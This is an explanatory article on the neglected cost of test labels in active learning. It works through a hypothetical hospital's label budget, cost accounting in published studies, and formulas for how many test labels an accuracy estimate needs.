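# Why the cost of test labels is neglected, and how to evaluate machine-learning systems when labels are expensive

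## What training, validation and test labels are for

Supervised machine learning builds a model from examples that come with the correct answer, called a label. A scan's label might be a diagnosis, and a sound recording's label its transcript. Labels come from people, experiments or another source the developer trusts. Developers use training labels to fit the model, validation labels to choose its settings, and test labels to measure how well the finished model works. Research on learning from few labels has mostly counted the training labels and assumed the others were available. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) write in *Active Testing*, a paper on how to choose test points economically, that the existing literature "largely ignores the cost of labeling test data".

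An imaginary hospital has 20,000 unlabelled scans in its archive and wants a model to detect whether a scan shows a certain disease. Only a specialist can label the scans, and the hospital has money for 1,000 labels. The 20,000 scans are the pool, the set of unlabelled inputs (or "points") from which the hospital can choose some to label. The 1,000 labels are its label budget, which has to cover every purpose, not just training.

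The time and money needed for 1,000 labels depend heavily on the task. The nuclear medicine doctors in *On the construction of a large-scale database* outlined defects in 1,500 lung studies, taking an average of three and a half minutes each. At that rate, the hospital's budget of 1,000 labels would take about 58 hours. Outlining the vessels of the liver takes far longer. For *Hepatic Vessel Map (HVM)*, a junior radiologist spent an average of 1.5 hours per case correcting machine-drawn outlines, and a senior radiologist spent another half hour checking them. A thousand such labels would take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The radiologists in *How green are large language models for radiology report labelling?* labelled written reports, not images, in a median of 40 seconds and for about 42 euro cents each. At that price, the hospital could label its whole archive for under €9,000 and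 would have little reason to ration labels.

### Loss, risk and the need for separate labels

A loss function scores a single prediction against its label. The simplest choice for the hospital is a loss of 0 when the model is right about a scan and 1 when it is wrong. A model that predicts a quantity, such as the width of a tumour, would more naturally incur the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The risk of a model is its expected loss on the inputs it will face:

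R = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its label, f(x) is the model's prediction, L is the loss, and E is the average over all the scans that the hospital might send through the model. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the error rate. The hospital cannot compute the risk exactly, because most of those scans do not exist yet, so it can only estimate it by averaging the loss over labelled scans.

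Averaging the loss over the training scans is convenient, but it usually underestimates the loss on new scans. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the loss on the training scans is low, and a large neural network can bring it close to zero by memorising them. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, course material from the French computing laboratory LORIA, describes independence as the "warranty" on a test error. The test points are independent only if they were kept out of the entire training procedure, including the choice of settings.

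Developers use validation labels to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. One example is the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters. The hospital might train five models at different learning rates, measure them all on the same validation scans and keep the one with the fewest errors. That model's validation score tends to be slightly too good, because each score is partly luck and picking the lowest error favours models that were lucky. To get an unbiased estimate, the hospital needs labelled test scans that it used neither to train the models nor to choose between them. Labelling each test scan takes specialist time that the hospital could otherwise use to label a training scan.

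### One round of active learning

Because the hospital can get so few labels, it matters which scans the specialist labels. Active learning means choosing the training points so that the model improves with fewer labels. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the standard cycle, which the hospital could run as follows. The specialist labels 100 scans drawn at random, and the hospital trains a first model on them. The hospital then uses this model to predict the probability of disease for each of the other 19,900 scans. Under the simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, a scan with a probability of 0.51 goes to the top of the list and a scan with 0.99 goes to the bottom, because a label is more likely to change the model when the predicted probability is near 0.5. The specialist labels the top 50 scans, and the hospital adds them to the training set, retrains the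 model on all 150 and repeats the process.

Settles illustrates the possible gain with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters. A simple classifier trained on 30 random labels reached 70% accuracy on the remaining points, compared with 90% when the 30 labels were chosen by uncertainty. On a real task, telling baseball messages from hockey messages, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with selection by uncertainty.

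Other trials have found less benefit from active learning. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, tested it at the National Medical Center in Seoul, where two ophthalmologists marked signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The training set grew from 81 images to 481, with 50 added each round. Choosing images at random improved the model fastest in the first round, when the model was still too poor for its confidence scores to be of much use. A mixture of uncertain and random images was ahead by the seventh round, but over three repetitions its lead over random choice was small enough to be noise. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four selection rules for detecting hate speech on TikTok, none of which reliably beat random sampling.

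So the hospital cannot assume that active learning will save labels, and checking whether it does also requires labels. To compare two selection rules on its own scans, the hospital would have to buy labels for the scans that each rule picks. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) calls this the validation paradox, because the comparison uses up the labels that active learning is supposed to save.

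Lüth and colleagues describe an active-learning cycle in which the developer ideally splits the starting labels into a training part and a validation part before the first round, tunes the hyperparameters on the validation part, and stops when performance there is good enough. They found that most studies of active learning mention no validation set and do not report where their hyperparameters came from. Their experiments used a validation set five times the size of the starting training set. In their smallest setting, with ten classes of image, they used 50 labels to start training and 250 to validate. A hospital that copied this ratio and began with 100 training scans would use 500 labels for validation, half of all the labels it has, before active learning had chosen any scans.

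The hospital uses test labels at the end, to find out how well its model works. Researchers use them much more often. They usually present active learning as a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training labels, and each point on the curve requires a measurement on the test set. The horizontal axis doesn't include the test labels used to measure that accuracy. Kim and colleagues, who treat expert time as the scarce resource in their design, scored every round on the same held-out test set, but their count of 481 images excludes that set. In research with public datasets, whoever built the dataset labeled the test set, often years earlier. In the hospital, the specialist who labels the training data must also label the test set, at the same fee.

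### Bias and variance of an estimate

Suppose the hospital now has a finished model and wants to estimate its risk. The reference method is uniform sampling: choose M scans at random, each with the same probability, have the specialist label them, and average the losses. A different draw of M scans would have given a somewhat different average. Statisticians therefore judge the method by imagining a great many repetitions. The bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the true risk. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Together they account for the whole expected squared error, as the lecture notes in UBC Statistics' *Estimating Risk and Test Error* set out:

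E[(R̂ − R)²] = bias² + variance

where R̂ is the estimate and R the true risk.

Uniform sampling gives an unbiased estimate of R if the archive resembles future scans. Each labelled scan is then a random draw from the population, so its expected loss is R, and the average of M such losses also has expectation R. The average has variance σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the loss across scans. Its standard error, σ/√M, is the typical distance between the estimate and R.

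The standard error of a measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the number of test labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If the model's true error rate is 8.5%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points for a test on 100 scans and about 1.4 for a test on 400. Kossen and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate from a small share of the pool can still be far from the true value the one time somebody runs the test.

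### Why training points cannot double as test points

After several rounds of active learning, the hospital has several hundred labelled scans. One problem with using them to measure the model's error rate is that they are not a random sample. Suppose 18,000 of the 20,000 scans are easy and 2,000 are hard, and a given model is wrong on 5% of the easy scans and 40% of the hard ones. Its error rate over the whole pool is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Uncertainty sampling favours hard scans. If they make up half of the labelled set, the expected error rate on that set is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%, which is 14 points too high. Labelling more scans in the same proportions would reduce the variance of the estimate but not this bias.

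In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) call this distortion statistical bias. To measure it, they held a model fixed and took the plain average of its loss over actively chosen points, which overstated the risk. Kossen and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger for overconfident models, which would make the labelled set unreliable for comparing two models as well as for estimating the risk of one.

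The other obstacle is that the hospital's model was trained on these scans, while the arithmetic above assumed a fixed model. The trained model may get nearly all of them right, including the hard ones, which makes the risk look too low. Farquhar and colleagues call this overfitting bias. Selecting hard points makes the risk look too high, so the two biases sometimes partly cancel. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, the balance depended on the model and the data. Overfitting bias was small beside selection bias for linear regression, which is too rigid to memorise much. The two were similar in size for a neural network on images of handwritten digits, and overfitting bias was much larger for a similar network on pictures of clothing. An error rate computed on the hospital's training scans could therefore be too high, too low or about right by accident, and the hospital would need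 a separate test set to find out which.

The partial cancellation can even be useful in training. When Farquhar and colleagues corrected the selection bias during training, linear regression improved, but their neural networks did no better and often slightly worse. This helps explain why active learning could work well for years even though most practitioners ignored the bias. Selection bias can't help a test in this way, because the purpose of a test is to estimate performance accurately.

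Cross-validation and reweighting each solve only half of the problem. In cross-validation, the developer trains on most of the labelled points, measures on the rest, and repeats this in rotation. No model is then measured on scans it has trained on, but the scans still over-represent the hard cases. Reweighting gives less weight to the points that the selection rule was most likely to pick. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a weighting of this kind removes the selection bias if the model does not depend on the labelled points. That assumption fails for a training set, because the model is fitted to those points. The correction works as intended in active testing, where somebody chooses test points for a model that is already fixed.

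The hospital therefore has to buy its test labels separately. Published estimates of what a project needs tend to omit test labels, even when the subject is the cost of labels. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) estimates how many expert labels a medical project must buy to reach a target accuracy, by fitting a curve to the results of a pilot. With the paper's recommended selection rule, the estimate is 435 training labels for 85% accuracy on fetal ultrasound images and 895 for 95% accuracy on brain MRI. These numbers exclude the labels in the test sets used to measure accuracy, which contain 5,271 ultrasound images, twelve times the estimated number of training labels, and 1,000 MRI images. The estimates also depend on those test labels, because each curve is fitted to accuracies measured on the test set.

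Using a large test set is reasonable for comparing selection rules, because the datasets already had their labels and a large test set makes the comparison more precise. Kossen and colleagues write that researchers can "cheat" with enormous test sets if they only want to see how good a training method is. But a hospital that budgeted for 435 labels based on such an estimate could train the model and then have no labels left to check that its accuracy had reached 85%. If labels are so expensive that a project must pick its training points a few dozen at a time, it makes little sense to treat the test labels as free.

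## Why test labels are left out of the count

Kossen and colleagues claim that researchers have largely ignored the cost of test labels, but the one paper they cite supports only part of that claim. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2019) argues that developers would need a random sample of labelled points to compare selection rules on their own data, and that collecting one "would defeat the purpose" of active learning. Lüth and colleagues later called this problem the validation paradox. Lowell and colleagues do not discuss what it costs to measure a finished model or examine how other studies count their labels.

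Lowell and colleagues' results show why developers would want to check a selection rule before using it. The researchers tried three rules on four text-classification datasets. At least one rule beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a developer has to commit to one rule beforehand, and individual rules beat random sampling in only 60.9% of cases. A small trial would not reliably show which rule to choose, because a rule that is ahead early on can fall behind later.

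The same experiments are an example of the wider omission, because their learning curves count only the training labels. The researchers reserved 20% of each dataset for testing and reported results after training on 10% and 20% of the rest. The movie-review dataset has 10,662 sentences, so testing used about 2,130 labels, compared with about 850 training labels at the first point and 1,700 at the second.

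### Budgets that cover only training

Some researchers write the label budget down as a formula, which makes it easy to see what they count. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) considers a developer who can buy two kinds of label for training images: a single class for the whole image, or a much more detailed label that assigns a class to every pixel. The developer must keep within the budget B:

α_c·C + α_s·S ≤ B

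Here C is the number of whole-image labels, S is the number of pixel-by-pixel labels, and α_c and α_s are their prices. The aim is to choose the C and S that give the best expected score on "a separate fixed test dataset". Computing that score requires pixel-by-pixel labels for every test image, but the budget has no term for them.

*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) uses similar notation. It defines one cost for annotating the classifier's training data and another for the classifier's mistakes. Estimating the cost of mistakes also requires labels. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* that calculating this cost requires a reliable estimate of the classifier's performance.

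Researchers were still leaving test labels out of the count in 2026, even in a study that gave every human labeller a price. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired crowd workers to sort news articles, consumer complaints and film plots into categories, then used their answers to compare eight ways of choosing what to label. They priced the workers from 1 to 10 in order of accuracy, with the most accurate costing the most. Each method had 100 units to spend in each of ten rounds, enough in total for 1,000 labels from the cheapest worker or 100 from the most expensive.

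The study's other labels were free. Each method started with 500 correct labels and could buy more for texts in a pool of 2,500. After every round, the researchers measured accuracy on 10,000 correctly labeled test texts. They also used 500 correct labels to rank the workers. At the lowest price, 10,000 test labels would have cost ten times a method's total budget. The cheapest workers also could not have supplied them, because the test labels had to be correct and the workers' average accuracy was 74% on the news articles, 79% on the complaints and 56.5% on the film plots.

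One of the study's most practical findings depended on this free test set. On the news articles, accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds, although it rose when the researchers started one method with only 50 or 100 labels. Totakura and colleagues conclude that buying labels beyond a certain point may not help, and that deciding when to stop is an important problem. A project that had bought only training labels could not have directly measured whether its accuracy was still improving.

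Reviews of the research can leave out test labels by definition. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 studies on finding software security flaws with few labels. It defines a method as label-efficient if it reaches a desired level of performance with fewer labelled examples, given the same dataset, training-test split and metric. Fixing the split makes the comparison fair, but it also means the number of test labels cannot count for or against a method.

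Khalal and colleagues do consider other hidden costs. They found that methods which save labels often require more computing to prepare the data, train the model or run it. They also complain that studies report label budgets in units that are hard to compare, and they propose a reporting checklist. It covers the unit of the budget, how the researchers selected the labels, and any weaker forms of supervision, but not the number of test labels. Eleven of the 46 studies used no training labels, for example because they only gave instructions to a large language model (LLM). For somebody adopting one of those methods, test labels could account for the entire cost of labelling.

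### The accounts of one study

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech on TikTok, compares seven ways of obtaining training labels, some from people and some from LLMs. The researchers paid six crowd workers to label 5,000 German comments as hostile to immigrants or not, then used 3,800 of the comments for training and 1,200 for evaluation. Active learning used 530 human labels, which cost $44. The full set of 3,800 human training labels cost $316, and having the LLM GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 comments cost $28. None of the seven conditions includes the cost of labeling the 1,200 evaluation comments. That cost, about $100, is included only in the $416 total for the whole human study.

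The evaluation set accounted for 4,350 of the study's 8,150 human judgements, or 53%, and over eight times as many as the 530 used for active learning. People often disagree about whether a comment is hostile, so the researchers collected several judgements on each evaluation comment and took the majority view, but collected only one on each training comment. All six workers judged 50 evaluation comments in a qualification test and another 200 in a pilot, and three workers judged each of a further 950, for a total of 300 + 1,200 + 2,850 = 4,350 judgements.

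The study divides its total cost of $416 equally among the comments, at 8.3 cents each, whether one worker judged the comment or six. At that price the evaluation set cost $100. Dividing the total equally among the judgements instead gives $222. Using the workers' pay for each phase, which the study also lists, raises the figure to about $251, because the qualification test and the pilot took longer per judgement than the main round.

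| How the $416 is divided | 530 labels for active learning | All 3,800 training labels | 1,200 evaluation comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per comment | $44 | $316 | $100 |
| Equally per judgement | $27 | $194 | $222 |
| By paid time | $23 | $165 | $251 |

Only the $44 and the $316 are the study's own figures. The others are calculated from its totals, and the last row assumes that all judgements in the main round took equally long. By any of the three methods, the evaluation set cost more than twice as much as the labels for active learning. These figures exclude the cost of an expert who relabelled 120 of the evaluation comments to check the crowd's majority view. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them.

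### Possible reasons for the omission

Explanations for why researchers leave test labels out of the count are partly conjecture, but the studies above can be used to check some of them.

Most experiments start from a dataset that is already labelled. Lowell and colleagues hid the labels of public datasets from their models and revealed them in batches, as if a person were supplying them. Kottke and colleagues say that research on active learning works through this kind of simulation, whereas a real project gets only one attempt and has no evaluation set. Ready-made labels make it easy to forget what a test set costs, but they don't fully explain why researchers leave that cost out. The training labels in a simulation are also free, and researchers count those carefully. In the TikTok study, the researchers paid for their evaluation set and still did not count its cost towards any condition.

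Reuse explains that case better. Each training method needs its own labels, but all the methods can share one test set. The TikTok study evaluated seven conditions with four base models and ten random seeds each, so at least 280 trained models were tested on the same 1,200 comments. Even at $251, the evaluation set cost less than a dollar per model. In such a study, it is natural to treat the training labels as a cost of the method and the evaluation set as a cost of doing research.

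Test sets also used to be a small part of the bill. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues (2013) report in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* that typical splits use 50% to 80% of the labels for training. Suppose a project has 8,000 training labels and 2,000 test labels. Leaving out the test labels understates its labelling bill by 20%. If active learning then cuts the training labels to 800 and the test set stays the same, test labels make up 71% of the total. Lowell and colleagues followed this pattern in their experiments, keeping a conventional 20% of the data for testing while shrinking the training set until it was smaller than the test set. The habit of ignoring test labels plausibly formed when training sets were large and survived when they shrank, but none of these studies traces that history.

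Kossen and colleagues suggest a more technical reason. Actively chosen test points need a correction for selection bias, and the correction they use was published only in 2021. They write that this is "perhaps why" the literature on active learning neglected the choice of test points. Their own review of earlier work makes this explanation less convincing. In 2010, Sawade and colleagues were already choosing test points by importance sampling, a technique from the 1950s that picks some points more often than others and reweights them to compensate. In the same year, Bennett and Carvalho published a method for evaluating classifiers on web-scale data that divides the test pool into groups and samples at random within each.

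Kossen and colleagues think both methods could be improved, because the importance-sampling method can draw the same point twice, which is wasteful when the pool is limited, and neither method uses a second model to predict where the errors are. Still, researchers who wanted to save test labels had methods a decade earlier. More importantly, counting test labels does not require any of these methods, because a random test sample has no selection bias to correct. The correction came late, which may help explain why few people tried to reduce the number of test labels, but it does not explain why people left those labels out of the total.

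Some researchers recognise the cost of test labels and argue against paying it. Kottke and colleagues write that a real project should not buy extra labels for evaluation, because this would raise the cost that active learning is meant to reduce. They tried instead to judge a classifier from the labels already bought for training and from the unlabelled pool, but none of the approaches they tested was reliable, even on a very simple artificial problem with two classes. In one demonstration, they cross-validated on 30 labelled points close to the boundary between the classes, where uncertainty sampling tends to select points, and the estimated accuracy was far too low. The estimate was too high when they used points far from the boundary.

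The disagreement is partly about what a labelling project is for. Labels used for testing are wasted if the only goal is to get the best model from the fewest labels. But the hospital also needs test labels if it has to decide whether its model is safe to use, because it needs them to estimate the model's error rate.

### When leaving test labels out is harmless

There is a good argument for ignoring test labels when comparing training methods. Suppose method A needs n_A training labels to reach some target accuracy and method B needs n_B, and the researchers test both on the same m labelled points. The difference in total cost is

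(n_A + m) − (n_B + m) = n_A − n_B

The test labels cancel out, so they cannot change which method needs fewer labels or how many fewer it needs. By this reasoning, Totakura and colleagues did nothing wrong in testing their eight methods on 10,000 texts, and the shared evaluation set in the TikTok study is fine too.

The argument applies to differences, but researchers often report savings as ratios. Suppose the hospital would need 600 training labels with random sampling and 300 with active learning. Researchers would report that active learning halves the number of labels. If the hospital also needs 400 test labels, it must buy 1,000 labels with random sampling or 700 with active learning. It still saves 300 labels, but that is 30% of the total rather than half.

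The main result of the TikTok study also shrinks when test labels are counted. On three of the four base models, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool did better than classifiers trained on the 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost ($28 instead of $316). A team starting from scratch would need an evaluation set with either approach. At the study's flat price per comment, its total would be $128 with the LLM's labels and $416 with human ones, so human labels would cost about three times as much instead of eleven. If the cost is instead divided by judgement, the totals would be $250 and $416, a ratio of 1.7. The researchers conclude that people remain essential for evaluation, so the test set takes up more of the total cost as LLMs make training labels cheaper. At the flat price, it accounts for $100 of the $128.

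The test labels also cancel out only if both methods need the same number. A developer who labels training points at random can roughly estimate the model's accuracy by cross-validation, without buying more labels. Kottke and colleagues show that cross-validation can be badly wrong after active learning, so even a rough estimate may require a separate random sample. In that case, leaving test labels out makes active learning look cheaper than it is. This matters less for a project that must prove how well its model works, because it needs a separate test set however it chose its training points. Bagdouri and colleagues note that cross-validation does not produce valid confidence intervals or test the exact model that goes into use.

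A fixed budget removes the protection. If the hospital has money for 1,000 labels and sets aside 400 for testing, it can train on only 600. A published learning curve might show that 1,000 training labels give 90% accuracy, but the hospital should look up the accuracy at 600. The TikTok researchers could also spread the cost of their evaluation set over hundreds of models, while the hospital has to spend the whole amount on testing one finished model.

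### What projects do in practice

A survey by Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, gives some idea of how working projects handle this. They questioned 144 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. The respondents described 33 active-learning projects since 2020 in which people did the labelling. The survey asked what made each project stop:

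| Reason for stopping | Share of the 33 projects |
|---|---|
| The budget ran out | 39% |
| Result on a held-out set with trusted labels | 30% |
| A fixed number of rounds or labels | 12% |
| An automatic stopping rule | 12% |
| A person's assessment of the model | 3% |

About ten of the 33 projects had bought or set aside trusted labels and used them to decide when to stop. Others may also have had a test set, since a project that ran out of money could still have tested its model at the end. The respondents considered 91% of the projects successful, but this was their impression, not a measured result. The sample also leans towards European academics, and the organisers emailed about 600 people who had published papers on active learning and may be more favourable to it than most. The survey can't show how common test sets are in general, but among these projects, running out of money was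 a more common reason to stop than reaching a measured level of performance.

Even the projects that stopped on a held-out result may not know how good their models are. Bagdouri and colleagues explain that as the training set grows, the measured score moves up and down around the true one, partly by chance. A team that stops the first time the score reaches its target is more likely to stop when chance has raised the score than when it has lowered it, so the final score tends to be too high. The held-out labels have then served as validation labels, so the team would need fresh test labels.

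Romberg and colleagues also found that uncertainty about savings still puts people off active learning. Of the respondents who had used it, 87% had wanted to obtain labelled data at minimal cost, but respondents also reported that nobody can reliably estimate the saving in advance, a difficulty that Lowell and colleagues had described.

### A field that counts both kinds of label

Legal document review has had more reason than most fields to count test labels. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers label some of the documents, and a classifier trained on those labels sorts the rest. The side using it may then have to convince a court that it works well enough.

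Bagdouri and colleagues set out to minimise the total number of training and test labels. Both kinds may require an attorney who charges $400 to $800 an hour. If the attorney could read sixty documents an hour, a test set of 1,000 documents would cost about $6,700 to $13,300. When both kinds of label come out of one budget, they write, "each new labeled training example is a lost test example". In their procedure, the team finishes training by any method, including active learning, before it decides how many test labels to buy. It then draws that many documents at random and tests the classifier once.

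Conditions in legal review are almost the reverse of those in academic research. No benchmark supplies labels for a new lawsuit, and the final test set is used to judge only one classifier. A wrong answer also has a clear cost, because a team that misses the agreed target by any amount may face expensive extra work. Researchers counted test labels under these conditions, which fits the idea that ready-made labels and shared test sets encourage other researchers to ignore the cost of test labels, although one field is not much evidence. Even in e-discovery, the search for digital evidence, counting them was not standard. In 2013, Bagdouri and colleagues wrote that considering the costs of training and test labels together was "unusual in e-discovery, and in most applications of machine learning".

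Later work on legal review found that buying more test labels can reduce the total bill. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) studied reviews that must find a required share of the relevant documents, and included the cost of the random sample used to check that share. A small sample gives an uncertain estimate, so lawyers must keep reading documents well past the target before the team can be confident of having reached it. A larger sample costs more at first but lets the team stop sooner. In almost all the scenarios they examined, spending more on the sample made the whole review cheaper.

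## How many test labels an accuracy estimate needs

The hospital can work out how many test labels it needs before it buys any. It first identifies the decision the test will inform, then sets how much error is acceptable for that decision and how confident it wants to be. It computes the number of labels from these.

### From a decision to a number

Suppose the hospital will use its model only if the model is right on at least 85% of scans, and the validation results suggest an accuracy of about 90%. The test must distinguish 90% from 85%, so its estimate can be off by at most 5 percentage points. The hospital chooses the usual confidence level of 95%, meaning that if it repeated the test many times with fresh random scans, 95% of the estimates would fall within 5 points of the true accuracy.

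With a loss of 0 or 1, the variance of the loss on one scan is p(1 − p), where p is the model's true accuracy. The standard error of the accuracy measured on n scans is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n). When n is large, the estimates from repeated tests follow a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The margin of error e is then

e = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

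and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/e²

For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 140 labels. A margin of 1 point takes 25 times as many, about 3,460.

| Expected accuracy | ±1 point | ±2 points | ±3 points | ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,604 | 2,401 | 1,068 | 385 |
| 80% | 6,147 | 1,537 | 683 | 246 |
| 90% | 3,458 | 865 | 385 | 139 |
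| 95% | 1,825 | 457 | 203 | 73 |

The formula needs a guess at the accuracy, which is what the hospital wants to measure. The hospital can base the guess on validation results or a pilot. Without any guess, it can use the 50% row, because p(1 − p) is largest there. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends the same formula for testing language models. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar number by simulation. They drew thousands of artificial test sets from the results of 19 models on 12 medical classification tasks, and typically needed about 250 cases for a margin of 5 points either way.

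The hospital can also use the formula to calculate the margin from the number of test labels. At 90% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of 5.9 points and 400 give 2.9. Using all 1,000 labels in the budget for testing would still leave a margin of 1.9 points, so the hospital cannot measure accuracy to within 1 point this way.

Even the 5-point margin is a weak basis for the hospital's decision. If the model's true accuracy is exactly 90%, the estimate will fall below 90% about half the time, which puts the lower end of the interval below 85%. With 139 labels, a test of this model therefore has at best an even chance of showing that its accuracy exceeds 85%. About 360 labels would raise that chance to 80%. A team whose model has to clear a fixed threshold should choose a margin well below the gap between the threshold and the accuracy it expects.

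### Why Hoeffding's bound gives a larger number

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, arrived at a much larger figure. They wanted to know how many validation labels it takes to measure a model's error to within 1 point with 95% confidence, and their answer was "nearly 20,000". They used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any n independent values between 0 and 1:

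P(|estimate − truth| < e) > 1 − 2 exp(−2ne²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.95 gives n = ln(40)/(2e²). A margin of 1 percentage point therefore requires about 18,400 labels, and a margin of 5 points requires 738.

The two formulas are easier to compare if Hoeffding's result is written in the same form as the first one:

n = 2.72² × 0.25/e²

The 0.25 replaces p(1 − p) because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the variance of the loss, so it must hold for the largest possible variance, which occurs at 50% accuracy. For a model with 90% accuracy, this multiplies the number of labels by 2.8. The 2.72 replaces 1.96 because the inequality holds for every sample size and every distribution of losses, while the normal formula is an approximation for large samples. This multiplies the number by another 1.9, so Hoeffding's bound requires 5.3 times as many labels as the normal formula.

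If the hospital has a reasonable guess at the accuracy, the normal formula is the better guide. When André and colleagues measured how well models outlined organs and tumours, Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as standard ones. A 0-or-1 loss also does not need a guarantee as general as Hoeffding's, because its exact distribution is known.

### Precision matters, and the size of the training set does not

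The number of training labels appears in neither formula. It matters only indirectly, because a better-trained model has a higher accuracy and so a slightly smaller variance. Measuring a 90% accuracy to within 1 point takes about 3,460 test labels whether the developer trained the model on a million examples or on 500. A test set of that size adds 0.3% to the cost of labeling a million training examples, but it is seven times the size of a 500-example training set. Even a margin of 2 points takes 865 labels, and the test set is smaller than the 500-example training set only if the developer accepts a margin wider than 2.6 points.

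Setting aside a fixed percentage of the labels for testing is therefore a bad idea. A developer who reserves 20% would have 250,000 test labels beside a million training labels, for a margin of about a tenth of a point, which is needlessly precise. The same rule would give 125 test labels beside 500 training labels, for a margin of 5.3 points. Oliver and colleagues noticed a mismatch between training and validation set sizes in research on learning from few labels. Many papers used a dataset of house-number photographs, kept only 1,000 of its training labels to imitate scarcity, and still tuned their methods on the full validation set of about 7,000.

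### Finite pools and repeated patients

The formula treats every scan as a draw from an unlimited supply. If the hospital only wants to know how accurate the model is on the 20,000 scans in its archive, each label also removes some of the uncertainty, because the hospital no longer has to guess about that scan. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Label, Evaluate*, note that a random-sample estimate converges to the value for the full pool as the number of labels approaches the size of the pool. For a pool of N scans sampled without repetition, the variance shrinks by the factor (N − n)/(N − 1), and the number of labels becomes

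n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

where n₀ is the number from the original formula. For a margin of 1 point, the correction reduces 3,458 labels to about 2,950 with the hospital's pool of 20,000, and to about 1,270 with a pool of 2,000. It makes almost no difference to the 139 labels for a margin of 5 points, because they are such a small share of the archive.

The hospital can use this correction if it only wants to sort its old scans. If it wants to use the model on future patients, the archive is itself a sample, and even labelling all 20,000 scans would leave a margin of about 0.4 points. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, draws the same distinction for text, between a collection that contains every text to which anyone will apply the classifier and one that is only a sample of those texts.

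The formula also assumes that the scans are independent, but they aren't if several come from the same patient. A model that misreads one scan of an unusual chest will probably misread other scans of it too. Anglin describes the standard adjustment, which multiplies the number of labels by the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of scans per patient. ρ measures how similar the model's results are within a patient, from 0 (no more similar than between patients) to 1 (identical). With ten scans per patient and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the hospital would need about 264 labels instead of 139. Testing only one scan per patient avoids the problem.

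### Small samples and accuracies near 100%

The normal approximation is unreliable when the sample is small and the model is nearly always right. If the true accuracy is 95% and the hospital tests 20 scans, the model will get all 20 right in 36% of such tests. The measured accuracy is then 100% and the estimated variance is zero, so the interval contains only 100% and excludes the true accuracy. In Anglin's simulations of high accuracies and samples below 50, this interval, called the Wald interval, often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and in some cases 60% or less.

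The Wilson interval avoids this. It tries out every possible true accuracy, computes the standard error that each would imply, and keeps those that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the measured accuracy p̂. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

*Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on classifying autism, applies this formula to a test with 57 correct answers out of 60, which gives an interval of 86.3% to 98.3%. The Wald interval for the same result is 89.5% to 100.5%. Its lower bound is too high, and its upper bound is above the maximum possible accuracy.

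The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a possible accuracy only if, at that accuracy, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of a score at least as high as the measured one, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. For 57 correct out of 60, it runs from 86.1% to 99.0%. It contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time at every sample size, but it is often wider than necessary. Anglin considers both methods reasonable. André and colleagues found the Wilson interval the most reliable for very small samples, though it was clearly better than resampling methods only below about 25 cases.

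Sample size changes these intervals much more than the choice of method does. For a measured accuracy of 95%, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives Wilson intervals of 83.5% to 98.6% with 40 cases, 92.4% to 96.7% with 400, and 94.3% to 95.6% with 4,000.

When the expected accuracy is near 100%, the hospital should also plan for more labels than the simple formula gives. For an expected accuracy of 95% and a margin of 5 points, Anglin calculates 93 labels, compared with 73 in the table above, using the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's. At 90% and a margin of 2.5 points, the difference hardly matters (562 labels compared with 554).

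### Guidance for clinical prediction models

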